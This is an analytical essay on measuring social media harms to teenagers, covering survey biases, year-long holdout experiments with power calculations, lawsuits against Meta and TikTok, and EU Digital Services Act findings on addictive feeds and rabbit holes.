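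A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people a problem affects over time. If the same 13% of teenagers received advances every week, the monthly rate would be 13% too. If each week's victims were chosen independently at random, it would be about 43% (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43). Following the same teenagers for several weeks would distinguish these two situations, which call for different remedies.

Non-response can distort the result more than errors of memory do. For example, Instagram might invite 1,000 teenagers to take a survey, of whom 100 have received an unwanted sexual advance. If half of those 100 answer, but only a third of the other 900 do, the survey will record 50 cases among 350 respondents, or 14.3% instead of 10%. The survey could instead underestimate the rate if people who had bad experiences are less willing to answer or have already left the platform. A larger sample would not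 correct this bias, but Béjar's earlier work suggests that good wording might reduce it. After his team rewrote Facebook's tool for reporting problems in language it had tested with teenagers, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed it rose from 11% to 82%, although the new version had more steps.

People also differ in what they call bad, and their standards can shift. Béjar argues that platforms have normalised sexual advances. If he is right, some teenagers will stop mentioning them in surveys, and the measured rate will fall even as the problem becomes entrenched. A school campaign about harassment could raise the rate even if the number of harassing messages stayed the same. Questions that describe behaviour are less vulnerable to these shifts than questions that use a label such as "bullying". Béjar's version asks whether anyone insulted, threatened or excluded the respondent,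 or spread rumours about them, but combining these in one question gives a threat the same weight as being left out.

To test the survey's validity, volunteers could download their messages, flag the ones that made them uncomfortable, and compare the dates with their survey answers. This would expose private messages, including those of people who never agreed to take part, so it suits a small validation study but not routine monitoring.

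### Tracing an experience to the recommender

Even a perfectly accurate rate of bad experiences would not show what caused them. A man who sends a girl a sexual message may have found her through Instagram's suggested accounts, a hashtag, a mutual friend or her school's page. If she were asked where it happened, as Béjar proposes, she could say it was in her messages, but she has no way of knowing how he found her. Ranking more plausibly contributes to negative comparison, because it affects which pictures of other people's bodies and holidays she sees. But her friends' posts can have the same effect, and she would see many of those in a chronological feed.

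The survey would be much more useful as the outcome measure in an experiment. A platform could randomly turn off a ranking feature for some teenagers and ask everyone the same questions. Misdated events would then inflate the rate about equally in both groups and largely cancel out when the platform compares them. Forgetting would shrink the difference but not reverse it. If respondents forget a fifth of all events, a true gap of 2 percentage points will look like 1.6. Non-response would still be a problem if the feature affected who answered.

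To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unwanted advances from 13% to 14%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a platform would need about 18,000 respondents in each group. That is manageable for a large company, since Instagram's survey reached more than six times as many people as both groups combined. For unwanted advances, however, randomising the girls who receive messages would not be enough. If the platform stopped suggesting the accounts of girls in one group to men they don't know, those men might write to girls in the other group instead, which would make the change look more effective than it was.

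### What the court cases revealed

The school districts' court filing that disclosed the halted Project Mercury also describes a 2018 survey of about 20,000 American Facebook users. Meta's researchers classed 3.1% as having severe problematic use and another 55% as having a mild form, and the company published the lower figure. The total depends on how many symptoms count and how often they must occur, so there is no single true figure. A law against increasing "problematic use" would therefore have to specify the cut-off, or the platform could choose the one that suited it.

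State attorneys general produced evidence about the cost of a remedy. In 2020 Meta ran an experiment, Project Daisy, that hid like counts, after research had linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health among some teenagers, especially girls. The company has long called the results inconclusive. Platformer reports that the states allege Meta expected hidden like counts to reduce its advertising revenue by 1% and then declined to make them the default. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) puts Meta's revenue last year at more than $200 billion, so 1% would now be about $2 billion a year. A change limited to teenagers would presumably cost much less.

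Few of these cases have reached a verdict. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). The next two teenagers due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two teenage plaintiffs. Meta settled with both, and Snap followed on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026), so the jury never decided the case.

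New Mexico has won more money from Meta. In its child-safety case, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in March and a judge added $567 million in August. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that a separate $25 billion penalty in October was for misleading statements to Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Meta plans to appeal, and its lawyer argued that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico had seen the statements, relied on them or been harmed by them. The judge could count violations anyway, because the law prohibits deception and sets a maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation. A rule against misstating safety figures would be much easier to enforce than a rule against causing distress.

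The Los Angeles verdict is weak evidence of how much harm a platform does on average. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence harmed one woman, and could do so without estimating the effect on anyone else. It also considered features such as autoplay and infinite scroll alongside the content the recommender selected.

Most states settled with Meta in August 2026, a week after Béjar testified at their trial. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will hide like counts for teenagers by default, limit their use at night and let them switch to a chronological feed. An independent auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to a committee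 of attorneys general. Béjar welcomed the agreement as a milestone but said parents should not treat it as an "all clear". Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, pointed out that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents would still not get the quarterly figures Béjar asked for in 2023.

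## The proposal for year-long holdout experiments

Many platforms already exempt some users, called the holdout group, from product changes and compare them with everyone else. These comparison groups would make a harm survey more informative. In March 2025 Moehring and colleagues proposed making such holdout experiments compulsory. A platform would have to exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and submit to an independent audit.

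Companies already test nearly everything they change. A large platform may run thousands of experiments a year, most of them for days or weeks, and launch dozens or hundreds of changes to its algorithms. Each test covers one change, so a company can pass every test without learning whether a year of changes left people better off. A holdout measures the combined effect directly. Adding up the gains measured in short tests tends to overstate the total, because the changes that score best include some that were merely lucky. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls this the "winner's curse".

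### How the experiment would run

The platform sets aside a group of users, say in January, and freezes their version of the product. Everyone else gets the year's changes. A new group starts the following January.

The guidance calls for a group that matches the user base in age, region and level of use, with extra people from groups at higher risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users. It does not explicitly require random assignment, but a law should, because two groups can match on all those characteristics and still differ in how lonely their members are.

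Even when a company freezes the holdout group's design, it has to keep retraining the models that predict what people will like, so that they cover new posts and topics. If it stopped, that group's feed would slowly get worse, and the new design would look good by comparison. A company could do this through neglect or on purpose, so Moehring and colleagues want the auditor to inspect both systems as well as the make-up of the groups.

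The twelve-month minimum may be too short. If a change launches in November, a holdout group that started in January provides only two months of comparison by the end of the year. In the 2019 Facebook experiment that Ravi Iyer described, the benefit of quality signals took about two years to appear. Keeping each group for two years, so that successive groups overlap, would allow enough time to assess changes launched late in the year and would help detect slow effects.

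At a minimum, the platform would track how many people in each group are still daily users after one, six and twelve months, survey or interview people about their experiences, and measure some broader harm or benefit such as wellbeing. The platform would choose the exact measures, and the choice of survey question matters as much here as it did for Instagram. It would publish only group averages and would not have to reveal what it had changed. This protects trade secrets and users' answers, but a change that raised distress by 0.03 SD and another that lowered it by 0.03 SD would cancel out in the published results. That is acceptable for a limit on total harm, but it doesn't help anyone find the harmful change.

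### Publishing weights and targets

Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to disclose the weights in their value models. Raw weights can mislead because they depend on units. X's weight on viewing time is 0.004 per predicted second. The company could write it as 0.24 per predicted minute without changing the order of any feed. The proposed remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the prediction it applies to. If predicted viewing time had an SD of 20 seconds and the predicted chance of a like had an SD of 0.05 (both invented figures), the results would be:

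- Viewing time: 0.004 × 20 = 0.08
- Likes: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

Viewing time would count for about three times as much as likes, although its raw weight is 125 times smaller. Measuring viewing time in minutes would give 0.08 again.

Under the proposal, companies would publish only which quarter of the list each weight falls into, along with the overall distribution, because they might claim that exact weights are trade secrets. X predicts about sixty things, so each quarter would contain about fifteen weights. In the earlier example, cutting the reply weight from 5 to 3 put the photograph above the insult, but the reply weight could easily stay in the same quarter after that change. The published information could show that a platform relies mostly on engagement, but it would not show many changes that matter.

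The other disclosure would cover the targets a company uses to judge its product teams. Technology companies commonly give a team an objective and a few numerical "key results", and may tie pay to them. The public learned the details of Facebook's 2018 target from leaked documents three years later, whereas an annual disclosure would have revealed them within a year. A company could publish one set of targets and use another internally, so an auditor would need to see the internal ones. Even genuine targets only show what a company is trying to do, and a team can miss a wellbeing target.

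For minors, the proposal goes beyond disclosure and would require platforms to optimise the default feed for "long-term value", meaning what users want on reflection. A platform with too little evidence about that would have to give minors a non-personalised feed.

### How many people the test needs

Leaving Facebook altogether improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), so one year's changes to a feed would probably have a smaller effect. A regulator might reasonably want to detect a difference of 0.02 SD.

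With n respondents in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n), in standard deviations. This is the typical size of the error due to chance. At the usual 5% level, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. So:

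2.80 × √(2/n) = 0.02

n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.02² ≈ 15.7 / 0.02² ≈ 39,000

If one person in ten answers, the platform has to invite about 390,000 people in each group. The number of respondents needed grows with the inverse square of the effect to be detected, so detecting 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 respondents per group and detecting 0.01 SD takes 157,000.

The platform can hold back fewer people by surveying more of those who have the new design, since that group includes everyone outside the holdout. If it gets five times as many respondents from that group as from the holdout group, the holdout group needs only about 23,500 respondents, which means holding back 235,000 people instead of 390,000. The platform can also reduce the numbers by asking the same questions at the start of the year. If people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves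 the number of people required.

A holdout would cost a large company little revenue. On a platform with 100 million users, a group of 390,000 is 0.4% of the total, and if the new design earned 5% more per user, keeping that group on the old design would cost about 0.02% of revenue. The same group would be a fifth of all users on a platform with two million. The Knight-Georgetown Institute acknowledges that large holdouts are hard for small services, and that any platform can run only a limited number at once. A law could exempt small platforms or require less precision from them.

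### Showing that harm stayed below a limit

If a law banned any "statistically significant increase in distress", the easiest way for a platform to comply would be to survey very few people. With 500 people per group, the platform would miss a 0.05 SD increase in distress from a new design about 88% of the time.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the platform. Medical researchers use these tests to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The regulator sets a harm margin, and the platform has to show that the true increase is probably below it. In the one-sided 5% version, it calculates:

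upper limit = measured increase + 1.645 × standard error

The new design passes if the upper limit is below the margin. The test is one-sided because only an increase in harm matters. If the design has no effect, an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.02 SD requires 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.02², or about 31,000 respondents per group.

| Respondents per group | Measured increase in distress, SD | Upper limit, SD | Significant increase on the ordinary test? | Passes with a margin of 0.02 SD? |
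|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.050 | 0.154 | No | No |
| 31,000 | 0.005 | 0.018 | No | Yes |
| 31,000 | 0.010 | 0.023 | No | No |
| 200,000 | 0.010 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |

The platform in the last row has made its users slightly more distressed, but by less than the legal limit. The platform in the third row may have done nothing wrong. Its data don't show an increase above 0.02 SD, but they can't rule one out either, so the sensible response is to order a larger test before imposing a fine.

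If platforms surveyed only 31,000 people per group, a completely harmless design would fail one time in five. Surveying about 54,000 per group would cut that to one in twenty. A design that raises distress by 0.01 SD would need 124,000 per group for an 80% chance of passing. Platforms would therefore have a reason to survey more people, whereas the ordinary test gives them a reason to survey fewer.

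### People who quit or do not answer

These calculations depend on respondents being representative of their groups, which they may not be if harmed users quit. In a hypothetical experiment, each group has 100,000 people, and a December survey reaches everyone still on the platform. Nobody in the holdout group has left, and 10,000 of them are in distress. In the other group, the new design has raised that number to 12,000, but 3,000 of those distressed people have quit. The survey therefore finds 9,000 distressed people among the remaining 97,000, or 9.3%, compared with 10% in the holdout group. The new design appears to have reduced distress, although it increased it by a fifth.

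The retention figures would show that 3,000 people had left, but not why. The remedy is to survey everyone assigned to a group, including those who have left, and count them in that group. Repeating the survey several times a year would also help, because someone who was miserable enough to quit in March may have recovered by December.

Non-response can do as much damage. Suppose 10% of people in both groups are in distress. If 9% of distressed users on the new design answer the survey and 10% of everyone else does, the survey will put distress in the new-design group at 9.1%. The gap of 0.9 percentage points is equivalent to 0.03 SD, so it could hide an increase larger than the whole harm margin. A platform would do better to invite 78,000 people per group and get half of them to answer, through payment or repeated reminders, than to invite 390,000 and get the same 39,000 responses from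 a tenth of them.

### Effects between friends

People in a holdout group keep the old ranking, but nearly all their friends have the new one. If the new ranking rewards insults, those friends may start writing more of them, and the holdout group will read them too. Suppose the new ranking raises distress by 0.04 SD, 0.01 by showing people more of the existing insults and 0.03 by leading people to write more. If the holdout group escapes only the first part, the experiment measures a difference of 0.01 SD, and with enough respondents the platform passes a test with a margin of 0.02. The proposal's instructions for building holdout groups do not address this spillover.

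One solution is to assign everyone in a town or school to the same design, so that most friends share it. This requires more respondents, because people in one town resemble each other, so a thousand answers from there contain less information than a thousand from across the country. The number of respondents must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of respondents per town and ρ is the share of all variation in scores that lies between towns. If ρ is 0.01 and each town supplies 1,000 respondents, the multiplier is 11, and the number required rises from 39,000 to about 430,000. With 50 respondents per town, the multiplier is only 1.5, so each group needs about 58,000 people spread over nearly 1,200 towns.

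Assigning towns would still miss publishers and politicians who write for the whole country, as the Polish parties did after Facebook's change in 2018. A regulator could compare countries instead, but there are few of them and they differ in many other ways.

### When the old design was already harmful

A year-long holdout experiment measures the effect of changes made during that year, so it cannot detect harm from the design already in place. If a feed already raised distress by 0.1 SD compared with a chronological one, and the company changed nothing important during the year, the holdout group and other users would be equally distressed and the platform would pass.

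Starting a new group each January makes this worse, because each year's harm becomes part of the next year's baseline. With a margin of 0.02 SD and large enough samples, a platform could add 0.015 SD of distress every year and pass each time. After five years the total would be 0.075 SD, which is larger than the improvement from leaving Facebook.

A law could prevent this by requiring a second, permanent comparison group whose feed does not use predicted engagement. Twitter's chronological control group is a precedent, and Moehring and colleagues cite a nine-year experiment in which Meta withheld adverts from some users. The permanent group should include new accounts. It would reduce time on the platform more than an ordinary holdout, because people use chronological feeds less. But if 0.4% of users spent 20% less time on the platform, as in Facebook's 2020 test, total time would fall by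 less than 0.1%.

### The ethics of holding people back

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content, but kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness". A 16-year-old in the group died by suicide in February 2022, and nobody can know whether the newer version would have saved him. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but didn't break its rules, while almost 10% broke them.

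Two senators asked TikTok why it had put minors in control groups (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). New York's attorney general added the test to an existing lawsuit. TikTok confirmed in court that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience" but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

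TikTok's experiment was a holdout, and a law based on the proposal would make holdouts routine. Withholding a change is easiest to defend when nobody knows which version is better for users. TikTok had made its change to reduce harm, and it wanted to learn how much the change would reduce engagement. It also withheld the change from far more people than it needed to for most purposes. Usage logs cover everyone, so non-response isn't a problem, and a holdout of about 20,000 people would have been enough to detect a change of 0.02 SD in time spent.

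Moehring and colleagues partly address this problem by letting platforms give both groups any change aimed at preventing direct and immediate harm, provided it does not increase engagement or revenue. This condition stops companies from passing off ordinary changes as safety measures, but it also excludes a change that prevents self-harm and happens to make the app more popular. The exemption is weaker still in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025), which turns the proposal into legal text. The bill leaves the exemption to the attorney general's discretion and otherwise requires a holdout for "all changes" to the recommender. Without an exemption, it would require tests like TikTok's. The exemption belongs in the statute, and an independent reviewer could decide which changes qualify.

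Excluding all minors from holdouts would be a mistake, because it would leave no experimental evidence about the people most of these laws are meant to protect. It would be better to have an independent board, as many drug trials do, that reviews interim results and can stop the experiment if one group is doing badly. An annual audit would come too late to do this.

New York also alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, safety tools that did not work. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes one of them, "Algo Refresh", which is supposed to reset a user's recommendations. Scientifically, such a tool would be the placebo that the Facebook deactivation studies lacked. But the people who received it had asked for help and, if the allegation is true, the company deceived them. Ordinary holdouts don't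 deceive people this way, though most people in them never find out that they took part. A platform could at least announce that it runs holdouts and let people opt out before it assigns the groups, which would keep the groups comparable.

### Who has adopted holdouts

Companies use holdouts voluntarily, but most are short and unpublished. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that most platforms run none longer than a business quarter. Outsiders can't impose a holdout on Instagram, but they can change feeds and moderation for consenting users on an open network such as Bluesky. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to design such a study from beginning to end. Results from Bluesky may not hold for Instagram, which has different users and a different ranking system.

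Two bills introduced in US states, the Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), would require year-long holdouts. Both follow the model bill closely. An Alabama bill included disclosure of weights and stronger user controls but not holdouts, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026).

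None of these texts sets a harm margin. Under the Illinois and Minnesota bills, a platform must run the experiment, publish the figures and pay for an audit, but it could meet these duties while reporting a large rise in distress. It might not have to measure distress at all. The bills require results on "long-term user value metrics", which the platform picks, and Meta could argue that its survey question about how likely people are to return qualifies. But a separate clause requires default feeds to maximise at least one such metric, so a bad result could become evidence against the company.

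Both bills also have practical problems. The Illinois bill would take effect in January 2027, but the attorney general would have until January 2028 to write rules on how to build the groups. The Minnesota bill covers only users in that state. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD among users aged 13 to 17, with a 10% response rate, would take about 780,000 invitations across the two groups, roughly twice the number of people that age in Minnesota. The bill would also let each user claim $5,000 per violation, so a platform with a million users there could owe $5 billion for a faulty report but might owe nothing if it accurately reported serious harm.

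The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests implementing the proposal in Europe through the Digital Services Act, which already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems create, and to undergo independent audits. The institute wants platforms to use holdouts as a leading tool for assessing those risks, and auditors to check how the platforms built the holdout groups. But the Act's relevant articles do not mention holdouts, so a platform can offer the European Commission other evidence instead.

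## The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Under Article 34, a company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, including serious negative effects on people's physical and mental wellbeing. It must also consider how the design of its recommender system contributes to these risks. Under Article 35, it must reduce the risks through measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

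The Act sets no maximum for any of these risks. A company breaches Article 34 if its risk assessment is inadequate, and Article 35 if its measures to reduce the risks are inadequate. The European Commission enforces both duties and has to argue case by case about what is adequate. In 2026 it issued three preliminary findings on feeds and wellbeing, each alleging both breaches.

A preliminary finding is closer to a charge than to a verdict. The company can examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission still believes the company broke the law, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion. A company can also end a case by making binding commitments, as TikTok did over advertising transparency in December 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). By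 mid-November 2026, none of the three wellbeing cases had led to commitments or a final decision.

### TikTok's addictive design

The February finding concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that a constant supply of new videos fuels the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". This autopilot mode is much like the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which moves on to the next item before the user has decided whether to stay.

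The Commission accused TikTok of disregarding important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It based this view on TikTok's own risk assessments, internal data and documents, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Its announcement gives no figures from this material, so outsiders cannot tell how many minors use TikTok at night or how much the four features add to that number.

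The Commission considered TikTok's existing screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and said parental controls take time and skill to set up. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system.

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers now want to test whether "addictive" is the correct term. The Commission may not need to prove that it is, because Article 34 covers harm to wellbeing in general. A feed that deprives teenagers of an hour's sleep could fall under it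 even if none of them meets a clinical definition of addiction.

### Instagram and Facebook

In its July finding, the European Commission made nearly the same case against Meta about the same kinds of features. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information it had about minors' use at night and failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use.

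The Commission said that users could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those switched on by default for teenagers, and that the tools did not meaningfully reduce use. It also considered the tips and mental-health links on Meta's separate safety pages insufficient. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make the recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

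Meta replied that the Commission had overlooked its recent changes. It said its Teen Accounts let parents block Instagram at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes (ABC News, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*, 2026). The effect of these controls depends on how many parents use them and how much their children used Instagram before. Suppose a tenth of parents set the night block, and their children had spent half as long on Instagram at night as the average teenager because these parents were already strict. Even if the block worked perfectly, teenagers' total night-time use would fall by only 5%.

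The Commission's argument has a similar gap, since a tool that most people dismiss can still be useful. If 90% of teenagers dismiss a reminder at eleven o'clock and the other 10% go to bed, the reminder has helped any of that 10% who weren't about to stop anyway. Meta could test the reminder's effect without removing anyone's existing protection by giving randomly chosen teenagers a stronger reminder and comparing their use with that of teenagers who have the current one.

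Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and suggests reading the decision as mainly strategic and symbolic. Article 35 helps the Commission because it mentions changes to a service's design and algorithms as possible ways to reduce risk. But it doesn't prohibit autoplay or infinite scroll, so Meta could argue that it may keep both if it reduces the risk by other means, though it would need evidence that those means work to make the argument convincing.

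### What night-time use can prove

Logs don't show why someone is awake at two in the morning. This would be a bigger problem for a law that capped night-time use than it is for the Commission, which under Article 34 only has to show that TikTok and Meta should have looked into the pattern. A company that finds many 14-year-olds online at that hour has good reason to ask why, even if some explanations turn out to be harmless.

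Using the same logs to measure compulsive use is harder. Suppose 10% of teenagers have problematic use according to a questionnaire, and 60% of that group are regularly on the app after midnight, compared with 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 teenagers, there would be 60 night-time users with problematic use and 180 without, so three-quarters of the night-time users would not have the problem. A platform could find the real proportions by giving a questionnaire to a sample of users and matching their answers with their logs. It would need consent, since the matched records would amount to health data, but it would only have to repeat the survey occasionally.

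The number of times people open the app can even rise when their total use falls. A teenager might open TikTok five times a day for 24 minutes each, for a total of two hours. If TikTok removed infinite scroll, she might open it nine times for eight minutes each, or 72 minutes. Her total time would fall by 40%, but the frequency of opening, which the Commission treats as a sign of compulsion, would almost double. An assessment should therefore report frequency, total time and time at night together.

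### TikTok's rabbit holes

The third finding, on 6 November, concerned "rabbit holes", where TikTok recommends more and more videos like those a person has already watched. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes this as harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Each video may be harmless and within TikTok's rules, so removing rule-breaking content would not solve the problem.

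A simple calculation shows how such a feed might develop. Suppose 5% of the videos a teenager sees are about sadness, and she watches them for three times as long as other videos. If the system divides each day's feed in proportion to the previous day's viewing time, the share rises to 14% on the second day, 32% on the third, 59% on the fourth and 81% on the fifth. If she taps "not interested" on the fourth day and this halves the number of sad videos relative to others, the share drops from 59% to 42%. But she still watches the remaining ones for three times as long, so the share rises to 68% the next day.

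The example fits the Commission's account of what goes wrong, although TikTok's real system is far more complicated and deliberately spreads similar videos out, a technique the company calls dispersion. Officials told journalists that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that "not interested" stops working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The Commission says this happens because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

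Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, studied some 20,000 videos, and brought in psychiatrists, psychologists and system-design specialists. They chose material that was legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them. One official said they had enough information without access to the exact algorithm, which is plausible, because a tester can observe what a feed recommends without knowing how it does so. However, the number of videos is hard to interpret without knowing the sampling method. Twenty accounts with 1,000 videos each would show how deep a rabbit hole can go, while 2,000 accounts with ten videos each would better show how many people are close to entering one.

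TikTok itself acknowledged in its 2025 risk assessment that watching a lot of "Concentrated Content" could harm wellbeing even if every video followed the rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok rated this risk together with extended use and social comparison. The combined rating was medium-high before TikTok's safety measures and medium after them, so readers cannot tell how serious it considers rabbit holes in particular.

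To support the lower rating, TikTok cited the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these removals are no evidence of whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up. TikTok did not state how much repetition its system allows, and it reported how many people used its controls but not what happened to their feeds afterwards.

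TikTok could produce better evidence. Comparing the feeds of the American users from whom it withheld its 2021 safety change with everyone else's would show how much the change reduced repetition at the time. A new experiment should compare the current dispersion system with stronger versions, because TikTok now knows enough about the risk that switching the protection off for anyone would be wrong.

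The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop basing recommendations on viewing time, test the algorithm regularly and make user controls easier to find. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Even an intuitive control can lose its effect after a few days, which a researcher could check by pressing "not interested" on several test accounts and counting similar videos over the next fortnight.

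### What outside audits have measured

Campaigners had run tests of this general kind before the Commission announced its finding. Amnesty International used test accounts set up as if they belonged to children. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes cases in which an account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some expressing suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Dittmer presents this as Amnesty's own research, and Amnesty campaigns for changes to TikTok, but anyone can repeat a test with new accounts. She also cites the Molly Rose Foundation, which found that risks to children on TikTok increased between 2023 and 2025.

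Test accounts show what the system can do to someone who behaves in a certain way, but not how many people behave that way. A script that lingers on every sad video is more consistent than most teenagers, who also watch football and their friends' jokes, though a depressed teenager may come close. TikTok's review of what the American boy who died had been watching shows that such a feed can occur in real life. We can't tell from it how common such feeds are, because TikTok reviewed his feed after he died rather than choosing it at random.

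Only the platform can measure how common rabbit holes are, and an average would not show them. Suppose a million users each watch 200 videos a day, and 2% of all views are of videos about extreme dieting. Every user might see four of these videos a day, or 20,000 users might see nothing else. To distinguish these cases, the platform has to report the share of users for whom such videos exceed some percentage of the feed. This requires sensitive records of who watches videos about dieting or depression, but a personalised feed already depends on records like that, and the platform would publish only totals. Test accounts avoid the privacy problem because they have no real user.

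Neither method measures how people feel afterwards. The Commission consulted psychologists and psychiatrists about the likely effect of repetition. Their judgement is a reasonable basis for precaution, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly varied how concentrated people's feeds were and then asked about their mood.

### Whether a platform could pass or fail

The Commission's demands range from settings that anyone can inspect to goals without a stated threshold.

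| What the Commission wants | How someone could check | What still needs a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default (Meta) | Open new accounts | How long a feed may run before it has to stop |
| Infinite scroll disabled "over time" (TikTok) | Open new accounts and keep scrolling | Whether this means a gradual phase-out or a stop after a long session |
| Effective screen-time breaks (both) | Compare use in randomly chosen groups | The smallest reduction that counts |
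| A "less engagement-oriented" recommender (Meta) | Compare the value model before and after | Which signals count as engagement, and how much their influence must fall |
| No viewing time as a signal (TikTok) | Inspect the inputs to the ranking system | Whether close substitutes are allowed |
| Less repetition of similar videos (TikTok) | Count themes in real feeds and on test accounts | The list of themes and the permitted share |

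A tester could already fail Meta for leaving autoplay on by default. The other demands leave more room for argument. For example, a platform could put a "show more" button after every 200 videos and claim to have removed infinite scroll. It could also record whether someone finished a video instead of how long they watched, but for a 30-second clip this is almost the same information.

Even an honest switch to explicit preferences might not be enough, because a teenager with an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos. The rule would therefore need to limit what the feed shows as well as the signals used to choose it. A limit of four dieting videos in a row would be easy to evade, because TikTok could insert one cooking video after every four and 80% of the feed would still be about dieting. A limit on the share of dieting videos in any 100 videos would prevent this.

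With a limit like that, secrecy about test methods would be less of a problem. The Commission could publish the measure and the permitted share while keeping the test accounts and their viewing patterns secret. Platforms would then know the limit but could not recognise the test accounts. At present, another company with a similar feed can't run the Commission's test on its own system. Officials said they were looking beyond TikTok, and a separate investigation into rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook continues.

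Dittmer considers slow enforcement and the lack of clear standards the Act's great weakness. She wants binding design standards and a requirement that companies prove with specific evidence that they comply. That requirement would reverse the burden of proof, as a non-inferiority test does. Officials described the November case as a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, a bill that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

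A platform can profit from slow enforcement. Suppose the changes would cut a company's European revenue by 10%, and Europe provides a quarter of its worldwide revenue. The changes would then cost the company 2.5% of its worldwide revenue a year, so delaying them for two and a half years would save slightly more than the maximum fine, which is 6% of worldwide revenue. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, according to IT-Online, and AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that a fine could follow in 2027. Refusing to comply after a final decision would be much more expensive, because the Commission can then add daily penalties.

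## European rules on ranking signals and addictive features

The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta have been slow partly because the Digital Services Act does not list forbidden designs. The Commission is now trying to create such a list. In September 2026, a week before the Commission proposed a new law on children's safety, a senior official said that a list covering matters such as addictive design and recommender systems could speed up enforcement (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don'ts list, EU official says*).

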